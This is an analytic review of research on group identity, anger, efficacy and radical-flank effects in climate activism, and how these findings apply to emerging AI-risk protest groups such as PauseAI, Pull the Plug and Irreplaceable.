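Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2015) argue in *Public division about climate change rooted in conflicting socio-political identities* that some outsiders belong to a rival group and are not just individuals who might or might not join. They surveyed 328 Americans who believed that humans are causing climate change and 120 who were sceptical. Both groups rated how strongly they identified with their own side, how angry they were at the other, and how much they thought their side could achieve. Because existing models disagree about which of these comes first, the researchers combined all three into one measure called group consciousness.

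Believers and sceptics with more group consciousness were more willing to act for their side. When they could divide a dollar between an animal charity and a campaign group for their side (the Climate Reality Project for believers, the Heartland Institute for sceptics), they also gave more to the campaign group. The same beliefs and feelings that motivate a climate movement can therefore motivate its opponents. Bliuc and colleagues warn that mocking sceptics is likely to make them angrier and more active. They think it more promising to persuade sceptics that their efforts are unlikely to stop climate policy.

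That advice goes beyond the data, which come from a single survey and can't show that angering sceptics makes them act. The researchers also asked everyone to choose between "believer" and "sceptic", so the survey couldn't show how many people normally think of themselves as either. Some respondents whom a standard questionnaire classed as "cautious" about climate change called themselves believers, and others sceptics. These people may not feel that they belong to either camp until someone asks them to choose.

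### When a radical group helps a moderate one

A movement usually contains several groups, and people who dislike one may join another. The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It can be positive, if they make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

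Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, looked for this effect in Britain in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week. It surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to identify more strongly with Friends of the Earth than they had before.

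The effect was small. If the estimate is in the survey's own scale points, greater awareness would account for only about 0.03 of the 0.08-point rise in average identification. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and may explain some of the rest. The measure of awareness was also poor, since about 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of a fictional organisation. Some people may have been more inclined to say yes in the second survey. But then their support for climate policies should have grown too, and people whose awareness had increased showed no tendency to support those policies more.

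Nor were they more willing to sign a petition, donate or take part in an event for Friends of the Earth. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with people who had felt distant from Friends of the Earth becoming less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about the blockade. An earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, against oil depots, did seem to make people more willing to act. Social Change Lab suggests that the public may see disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than disrupting drivers.

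Experiments can separate the effect of a radical group from that of other news. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, one on animal rights and one on the climate. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group that either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The group wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. When the other group had used violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and were more willing to act for them. The other group's demands made no difference, so moderates may gain little from allies whose demands are more radical but whose tactics are not.

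*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reported mixed results. In its British experiment, on a dispute over university catering, a peaceful group gained support when another group harassed people and injured a security guard. In its American experiment, on fracking, support for the peaceful group did not rise significantly. The violent group lost support when participants could compare it with a peaceful one.

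Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with Americans and found no effect. The sample was small, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs only from about -0.35 to 0.35 standard deviations. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the original estimate of 0.50, but it is compatible with the smaller effects that Simpson and colleagues found.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of a radical group on support for the moderate group |
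|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | 2,772 | Up about 0.14 standard deviations in each |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 485 | Up 0.50 standard deviations |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | 455 | No significant change |
| Kane, US | 127 | No significant change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | 8,001 | No evidence of an increase |
| *They're going too far*, Austria | 1,407 | Up, but only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals |

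The Austrian experiment helps explain why the other studies found conflicting results. It compared moderates who distanced themselves from the radicals' actions with moderates who endorsed those actions. Those who distanced themselves gained support because people saw them as less radical and identified with them more. A radical group therefore seems to help a moderate one only if the public can tell them apart.

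Participants in an experiment can easily tell a radical group from a moderate one, because they read about both by name within a few minutes. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a positive effect more likely. Outside the laboratory, people may hear about the groups weeks apart, and opponents can present them as one. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes research on German news coverage in which right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protest as criminal, including that of Fridays for Future. It also summarises a review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radical groups can help or harm moderates and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. In the experiments by Simpson, Dasch and their colleagues, by contrast, moderates gained from other people's violence or at least did not lose. This may be because nobody in the experiments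 was trying to blame the moderates for the violence.

### Scientists in lab coats

Activists can also widen a movement by showing that people like them belong in it. *Scientists as activists* (Finnerty, 2026) draws on two years spent with Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of about 400 people who wear white lab coats at protests. The coats made the scientists easy to recognise and gave them a common symbol. One member said friends had joined only after seeing the scientists act as a group. At a 2019 protest, police carried scientists in lab coats off the road without arresting them, although this protection did not last.

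Several sociologists and anthropologists said the same lab coats had discouraged them from joining, because they don't work in laboratories. Finnerty, a social psychologist, hesitated to wear one at first but later saw it as a sign of belonging. Social scientists in the network held a symposium that drew more than a hundred colleagues, but they never found a symbol of their own.

The network also requires members to have at least a master's degree in a natural or social science. When people without one asked to join at a large demonstration in 2023, members politely turned them down. This rule limits the group's size but protects the credibility as scientists that makes it useful to the movement. Members of the public kept asking whether the protesters were "real" scientists, and lab coats would not have reassured them if anyone could wear one.

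Finnerty was an active member and mostly met people who had joined, so the study can't show how many scientists the coats attracted or put off. Finnerty's doctoral thesis, *Scientists as Activists* (2024), reports a survey of 329 scientists in 41 countries. Those who saw science and activism as compatible were more involved in activism, and this mattered more than how strongly they identified as scientists. Seeing respected colleagues at a protest may help scientists reach that view, although those who already protest also have good reason to decide that the two are compatible.

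### Can a wider "we" include the bystanders?

Emina Subašić, Katherine Reynolds and John Turner proposed the political solidarity model in 2008 to explain how a minority wins over a majority. It involves an authority, a minority that challenges it, and a majority that has not taken sides. The majority usually sees the authority as representing people like them. If they come to think that the authority has betrayed values they share with the minority, they stop seeing it that way and may join the minority in opposing it, as members of a wider group that includes both.

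On this account, the neighbour could march as a parent or a citizen without becoming an activist. He might do so if he decided that a government that approves a new oil field has broken its duty to the country's children, and that the marchers are defending something he believes in too. The activists could keep their own identity, as long as he saw them as part of a larger group that he also belonged to.

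Some of the evidence fits, since participants in Chile's 2019 uprising recalled a common "we" of this kind forming against the authorities. A broad identity also need not be weak. In the German survey by Hrabetz and colleagues, identification with environmentalists in general predicted action among the group members.

The model is harder to apply where the public is already divided. Sceptics who identify with their own side are not an undecided majority, and anger at the government may lead them to oppose climate policy. A wider identity can also carry party associations, as when stories of climate groups' victories moved Democrats but few Republicans. Nor does the model settle how moderates should treat radicals. Solidarity suggests standing by them, but the Austrian experiment suggests that moderates win more support by keeping their distance. Moderates may be able to do both by defending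 the shared goal and rejecting the tactic, but the experiment compared distancing with endorsement, so it doesn't show how well a mixed message would work.

Bliuc and McGarty, in *Overcoming the social barriers to climate consensus*, recommend stressing goals that believers and sceptics share, such as clean air and better public transport. This could win support for particular measures, but a sceptic who supports better public transport has not joined the climate movement or turned against an authority. To test the political solidarity model, researchers would have to ask bystanders both how close they feel to the activists and whether they think the government still represents people like them. If protests make bystanders feel closer to the activists but don't change their view of the government, they may admire the activists and still leave the matter to the government.

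## Who is organising around AI risk, and as what kind of group?

Outsiders have had little time to form a picture of the typical AI activist, because until recently there were so few. PauseAI is a network of local organisations that want to halt the development of more powerful AI, which they fear could escape human control and kill everyone. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, recalls in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that he was one of two people at the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By October 2026, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Britain's campaigners also included artists, housing activists and schoolchildren, and many of them had worries other than extinction.

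### How big are the protests?

PauseAI's London protests were still attracting only a few dozen people in the summer of 2025. On 28 February 2026 it marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm AI is already doing. They walked from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's, and called on the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak at about 300 and cites Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. A volunteer's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), mentions "thousands", which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' figures.

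In September, warnings from inside the industry brought in far more people than the march had. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon resigned from the same company and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot, and campaigners took Hubinger's warning to Downing Street, as IBTimes UK reported in *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

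In the United States, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a college north of New York City.

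| Date | Event | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest, London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London | About 300 at its peak |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI walkout, United States | Two dozen at OpenAI, dozens at SUNY Purchase |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

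The last two figures come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on an AI news site. They are less certain than the February figure because it isn't clear who did the counting. PauseAI called the November rally its largest yet. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised the December march, which went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

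PauseAI UK thinks its protests double in size roughly every seven months (*One year of PauseAI UK*). At that rate, 300 marchers in February would grow to about 710 by 21 November, so a turnout of 1,000 would be above the trend. But the trend is based on a handful of protests, and Pull the Plug brought about half of the February marchers.

PauseAI UK hopes to bring a million people to Westminster. If it started with 1,000 people and the number doubled every seven months, that would take almost six years. The group imagines getting there faster if an AI disaster that humanity survives makes millions of people realise their lives are at risk, and its volunteers are ready with a date and a sign-up page.

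### Humanity, workers, students or neighbours

The groups invite people to join as members of very different communities.

| Group | Who "we" are | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Everyone whose life advanced AI would endanger | A worldwide pause on developing the most advanced AI, backed by a treaty |
| Pull the Plug | "Ordinary people" with no say over AI | Citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI bind the government |
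| Irreplaceable | Workers, students, residents and others who bear the costs of AI | A freeze on AI development, and federal regulation |
| Campaigns against data centres | People who live near one | Limits on building them |

PauseAI comes closest to speaking for humanity. It presents its cause as one of common-sense values that everyone shares, keeps its tone measured and stays out of party politics. It concentrates on AI that does not exist yet, partly because it expects to grow faster that way than groups focused on current harms. When Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, a PauseAI supporter objected to the label "anti-AI", saying that most members considered themselves techno-optimists. Another said they opposed only artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any mental task.

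Pull the Plug also denies being anti-AI. On its *About Us* page, it objects to a handful of American companies deciding how everyone else will live with the technology. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, founded the group in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The form on its page *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc for the December march. A trade unionist could march beside other trade unionists without first deciding to be an AI activist. After the march, the organisers held an open meeting on the results of what Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes as Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

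Irreplaceable appeals to an even broader group. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched it in August 2026. On its page for the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, it promises that "we" will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. A later version of the page lists 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, whose climate victories featured in the most effective message in the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues. Only a few partners, such as Stop the AI Race, exist mainly because of AI. Members of most of the others already thought of themselves as nurses, students or climate activists, and the walkout let them act on AI while keeping that identity.

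The page also compares the walkout to the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. It credits the marchers with making Washington and Moscow step "back from the brink", but gives no evidence for this.

Residents near data centres have the most concrete grievance, since the buildings take up land and use water and electricity. Opposition to them grew sharply in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch. In Britain, the environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the February march and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres the same weekend. These campaigners share an opponent with PauseAI, but a company could satisfy them by building elsewhere or using less water, which would not make its AI safer.

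Technology employees mostly appear in these campaigns as witnesses. Irreplaceable's page quotes Hubinger, Coxon and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". It also quotes the heads of both companies on the dangers. A researcher who agrees with the protesters may still find it hard to join them, because staff at PauseAI US, which is independent of the rest of PauseAI, have said publicly that it is wrong to work for an AI company at all. Employees could more easily support Stop the AI Race, which wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same.

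### Why people join

The February march attracted people with all these concerns. Many mentioned data centres' water use to Transformer's reporter. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they thought AI companies were stealing their work. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe yet, but came because he was worried about extinction. Hardly anyone the reporter asked had followed that week's main AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had reached well beyond people who work on AI policy.

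Students at the October walkout had more personal reasons. Ryan Dolinsky, about to graduate from SUNY Purchase, worried that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs students hope to get. A classmate thought people were forgetting how to write. In Boston, organisers expected speakers to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Jobs and inequality also came up at the December march, as Kumar (2026) reported in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* on an Indian news site.

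Even PauseAI attracts many people who are not mainly worried about extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The group keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction and tries to bring every conversation back to it. This estimate is one organiser's impression of one small national group, but it fits with PauseAI UK's expectation that many people will find lost jobs or autonomous weapons easier to imagine than extinction. PauseAI UK treats these worries as a stepping stone.

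It's not clear that people take the next step. PauseAI has written that marchers who came to the February discussion meeting because of current harms ended up agreeing on a pause of their own accord. But one participant remembers people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their concerns, with nobody seeming to change their mind, and extinction making the final list because some of those present already believed in it. Before the march began, the organisers had agreed to demand a pause.

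A broad appeal can also put people off. The writer Robin Sloan joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in July 2026 because its demand was so precise, and says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. Another protester, who mainly feared extinction, complained that a PauseAI speaker at the February march never mentioned that risk.

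Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before. The group sees this as a strength, because it makes the protests more newsworthy and may reassure people who don't think of themselves as political. It could also be a limitation. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that its protests are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

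PauseAI gives some people a way to act on their fears about AI. One software developer, who had followed the debate through podcasts, joined in early 2026 after watching a talk from one of the group's conferences. He first met people who shared his fears at the next conference, in Brussels. He has since left his job to volunteer full time, and says that he could not have worked in AI safety research but can organise events and recruit others. People who tried PauseAI and stopped taking part have had less reason to write about it, so his experience may not be typical.

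### Does AI safety need a crowd?

Before these groups appeared, people who worried about advanced AI mostly tried to influence it from inside companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a British institute that tests advanced models, and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

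PauseAI argues that such gains will remain fragile until politicians have voters to answer to. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. A politician's staff told an Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed that most Australians were worried about it. PauseAI also considers this work neglected. It says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. A network of American political committees that supports pro-AI candidates launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

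Social Change Lab, which studied the M25 blockade, reaches a similar conclusion in a report that Transformer quotes. The lab describes most advocacy on AI safety as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and thinks social movements may suit a technology that changes so fast. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, points to the climate movement, in which groups with very different tactics could work together because they all wanted to limit warming. She isn't sure that people with worries as different as copyright, jobs and extinction could agree on a shared goal, but suggests that regular meetings might help them find one.

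The researcher and writer Anton Leicht disagrees. In a post that Transformer quotes, he predicts that simplistic slogans will take over a broad movement and "muddy the policy conversation" with misguided or unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would outnumber those who understand it. He cites the water use of data centres as an issue where the two sides can't agree even on the facts.

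Rogers replies that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. PauseAI answers that supporters don't need to write good policy. Specialists can brief a politician on the details, while letters from constituents, even clumsy ones, show that voters care. This answers part of the objection, since an MP may well count letters rather than study them. But it doesn't help if constituents ask for something else, because a politician who receives a thousand complaints about data centres will probably act on those complaints.

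Leicht also worries that a popular campaign links serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a senior member of Stop AI, a group known for blocking the company's doors. Stop AI said that the man had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities. PauseAI US said that it had never worked with Stop AI. But it had helped organise a protest with the same man the year before, and an outsider could easily confuse two groups with such similar names. The Austrian experiment on moderate and radical climate groups suggests that keeping a distance helps only if the public notices it.

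PauseAI bans illegal action by its members. Rogers accepts that violence can discredit a whole movement, but she thinks confrontation can also help. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which let more moderate groups win policy changes.

Both sides worry that AI will become a party issue, as climate change has in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says this must be avoided "at all costs". The walkout may have made it more likely, because many of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive organisations and the two senators quoted on its page are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

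### Who would steer a large movement?

Some critics accept that a mass movement could become powerful but expect more experienced political operators to take it over from its founders. They cite, for example, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to restrain the railways and which the railways may have ended up using to suppress competition. Similarly, AI companies might respond to public anger by setting up their own safety body, then persuade governments to ban all research except their own. These critics consider quiet negotiation safer because outsiders have less chance to redirect it.

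PauseAI takes this danger seriously and guards against it partly through its name, which commits it to a particular demand, and partly through members who know how industries have behaved before. When the group discussed ethical investment guidelines, a volunteer who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham scheme, and gave examples of greenwashing.

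PauseAI's more persuasive reply is that people will organise against AI with or without it, perhaps over jobs or copyright, so the real choice is whether anyone in that movement cares about extinction. The October walkout supports this, since it took place in 50 cities and campuses and PauseAI was not among its listed partners.

The inside game and public campaigning are less separate in practice than in this argument. ControlAI persuades British politicians to sign statements on extinction risk and does not hold demonstrations, but it has also flown a blimp over an international summit. PauseAI UK's best-documented success also came through the inside game. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, which criticised Google DeepMind for failing to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to a new model before release. The company did provide early access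 to a later model. The letter may have contributed, although Google could have had other reasons. PauseAI UK collected the signatures when its protests were still attracting only a few dozen people.

In one of the two futures it describes for itself, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each MP, would contact politicians whenever AI came up, and no mass movement would be needed. The model is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a legislator's phone ringing for five weeks. A lobby of that kind would be easier to keep focused on extinction than a march of a million people, but it would look less like the public and more like any other interest group.

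Miller prefers a more hopeful precedent, the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. The campaign began in 1787 and ended the slave trade in 1807, but abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades, which is too slow for campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

The events of September 2026 support both sides of the dispute. A few insiders alarmed more people in a week than PauseAI had reached in three years of protest, which suggests that the public listens to experts. But many of those people then looked for a group to join, and PauseAI already existed. Most have done little more than sign up. About 1,000 people came to the November rally, and even if all of them had joined in September, they would be at most one in twenty of the new supporters.

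## Which findings from environmental movements carry over to AI risk?

Far more people worry about AI than campaign about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. September's warnings from insiders were still in the news and may have raised these figures, but the concern is not new. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for more regulation was 66% in October, up only six points since December 2025.

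Social Change Lab calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". When it applied for money on Manifund, a funding platform, to study this gap, it wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. There is still very little, so most of what SIMCA and SIMPEA imply for AI is inferred from research on other movements. The direct evidence is mainly about which harms motivate people.

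### A group that includes people who use AI

If AI resembles climate change, people will act when they identify with a group that already supports restraining AI. Vesely and colleagues found that identifying with neutral groups predicted environmental behaviour much less well than identifying with pro-environmental groups. This suggests that a nurse's attachment to other nurses will do little for an AI campaign until nurses start to see AI as their issue.

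*Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* provides the nearest direct evidence, from six studies with 3,312 participants. Thinking about robot workers made differences of race and religion seem less important and strengthened people's sense of a common human identity. Climate campaigners have found it hard to get people to think of themselves as members of humanity, partly because nobody is outside that group, whereas AI provides an outsider. But the studies measured prejudice and acceptance of other groups, so they don't show whether this shared identity would lead people to act politically, for example by writing to a legislator about a treaty.

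Many potential recruits also use AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. An identity built on refusing AI would exclude these people, although many would support the campaign's demands. Navigator Research found that even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans want more regulation. Climate activists have a similar problem with cars and flights, and some now have it with AI too. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) points out that they must decide whether to use a technology they may be campaigning against.

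A King's College London survey published in 2026 found that 42% of adults in Britain deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security. Some of them like AI. They might be easier than other people to recruit to a movement on AI risk, but limiting chatbot use is a private choice and need not involve identifying with a group. It seems safer to define the movement by what it wants from governments and companies than by whether its members use AI.

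AI also differs from climate change in that it has no settled place in party politics. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Because the partisan gap reversed within two years, views on AI are probably not yet part of Democratic or Republican identity, so a campaign can still recruit from both parties. They could quickly become part of it if one party took up the cause.

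### Anger needs someone to blame

SIMCA predicts that anger at whoever is responsible will motivate people more than the judgement that AI is dangerous. Social Change Lab's message experiment supports this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes the experiment as a pre-registered trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, compared with the roughly 1,600 the Lab had planned for. Each participant read about one or more harms from AI, and the researchers then measured willingness to act.

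| Harm | Score for mobilising people |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The highest score was exactly 100, so the scores probably measure each harm relative to the others. In that case, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it, or that environmental damage moved seven times as many people to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, as we would expect from SIMCA. But the trial randomised what people read, not how angry they became, so people already inclined to campaign may simply have been angrier.

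*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), an American study that tested messages on 1,063 people, also found extinction the least effective message. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential change can be, and can't see themselves in a story about human extinction. Another possible explanation, based on SIMCA, is that a future extinction can sound like an accident, with nobody yet to be angry at, whereas somebody has already wronged a flooded village or a dismissed illustrator. Neither study tested this.

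That could be easier to fix for AI than for climate change, because the people in charge are few and unpopular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, respondents who avoided AI often complained that companies were forcing it on them through search engines and built-in features. A campaign could therefore describe extinction as a gamble that companies are already taking with other people's lives, which gives people a current wrong to oppose and someone to blame for it. Jacob Coxon made this kind of accusation in September, and a surge of sign-ups followed. Both message studies predate his accusation, so they can't show whether extinction would still rank last.

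People may not act on the harm that frightens them most. Transformer reports that in Social Change Lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Job losses often top surveys of concern but ranked well below environmental damage in the trial. Polls that rank worries are therefore a poor guide to which issues would bring people to a meeting.

They also don't show what people would ask for once they got there. More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, which suggests that people who have read about quite different harms will support the same general demand. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms,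 so campaigners may not have to choose between the two. But signing a petition takes seconds, and people who give up their evenings usually want something specific. According to the essay, more than 800 American community groups oppose data centres, and most of their members want to keep a building out of their town.

### What other people seem to be doing

SIMPEA predicts that how members act on their loyalty to a group depends on the group's norms, and in Rees and Bamberg's neighbourhood study the participation norm was the best predictor of joining. For AI, the norm about what people approve of differs from the norm about what they do. Most people approve of restraint, but hardly anyone can see their neighbours campaigning for it.

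Campaigners could publicise how widely the public supports keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to do this. The winning climate message in the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues included a figure of this kind and said that many people underestimate it. Inferring that the same approach would work for AI assumes that people underestimate how many others agree with them, which may not be true after a September of front-page warnings.

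The most direct evidence on norms in an anti-AI group is less encouraging for anyone who wants a broad movement. *Rage against machine learning* analyses 363 posts from an online forum of artists who oppose generative AI. Shaming or mocking people who use or defend AI was the most common theme, and these posts drew the second-highest number of laughing reactions. The mockery may well bring the artists closer together, but it also casts about half of American adults as opponents. Bliuc and colleagues' study of climate sceptics suggests that ridicule can give opponents an identity of their own. A single forum of artists, many of whom fear for their livelihoods, can't show how common such mockery is elsewhere.

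### Can the public change anything?

People who believe that citizens can influence AI should be more willing to march, lobby and write letters. Pollsters have often asked people whether AI worries them, but much less often whether they think they could do anything about it. The closest measures are narrower or vaguer. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that many people feel they have little say over AI in their own healthcare and would like more. In Britain, *UK AI Compass* looked at voters who had left the governing Labour Party, a group especially likely to worry about AI. Those who had given up on the political system tended to move to the right-wing party Reform, while those who thought somebody could still fix it tended to move to the Greens.

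This resembles the finding that confidence affects what people do with their anger. *From outrage to action*, a study of political behaviour in general, also found that the relationship between anger and prosocial political outcomes depends on efficacy. But people who don't trust politicians to act may still believe that campaigners can make them act.

Power over AI is much more concentrated than power over emissions. Cutting emissions means changing power stations, farms, factories and homes all over the world, while a rule binding the few companies able to train the most advanced models could have a large effect at once. That ought to make victory easier to imagine, but each company can argue that a rival would overtake it if it held back, and voters in one country can't vote in another. Organisers will probably have to explain how pressure in London or Washington could lead to restraint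 elsewhere before people believe they can win.

AI groups may also have little time. They have had about three years to collect victories they can cite in their messages, compared with decades for climate groups. Urgency could still help, because in the 2008 meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues, efficacy seemed to matter more for sudden grievances than for lasting disadvantage. AI may work like a sudden grievance if people feel that it has just been imposed on them.

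FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI for the public good. The research behind it involved 8,255 Americans, according to the institute's methods supplement (2026). The advice suits campaigners against biased algorithms better than campaigners who think nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. But the second group still has a reason to avoid calling disaster inevitable, since people who believe it is inevitable have no reason to join.

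### Marchers and employees

The climate evidence on participatory efficacy is mixed, and the experiments on turnout are more useful here. In Hong Kong and Germany, expecting a bigger turnout made people less likely to join, and the same probably holds for large AI marches. But when an AI protest draws only a few hundred people, a sympathiser is more likely to think that it is too small to matter than that her presence is unnecessary, so news of growing numbers might encourage her to join. No experiment has tested this on AI protesters.

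AI differs most from climate change in the influence of the people who build it, as September's warnings showed. Employees can't count on being heard, but they have a far better chance than marchers. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By Fortune's count, Coxon's resignation was at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and the earlier ones had much less effect on the public.

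Employees can also withhold work that few others can do, but they face a free-rider problem too. In a hypothetical case, a company relies on 50 specialists to train its next model and can hire five replacements a month. If one resigns in protest, the company fills the post in about six days, and the employee has given up a salary for very little. If 30 resign together, replacing them takes six months. An employee might therefore sensibly promise to leave only if 29 colleagues do the same. Such conditional promises are familiar in the theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start.

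*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that little research exists on collective action by people inside AI laboratories. Climate research is only a rough guide to how these workers might see themselves. In Finnerty's survey, scientists who thought activism was compatible with science were more involved in it. By analogy, AI researchers may be more willing to act if they see speaking out as part of doing their job well, and less willing if campaigners tell them the job itself is wrong.

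### Would fear of AI encourage a race?

Group-based control theory suggests that people who feel powerless may turn to their nation. If so, warnings about AI could strengthen support for a national effort to build it first. President Trump has resisted slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of Americans currently rate competing with China as highly important, far fewer than say the same about human control of AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports from the same poll of 2,140 people that the two parties largely agree on human control but differ more over competition with other countries. These questions don't make people choose between the two goals, though, and a person can want both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed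 development, but the question did not include the possibility that a rival might keep going.

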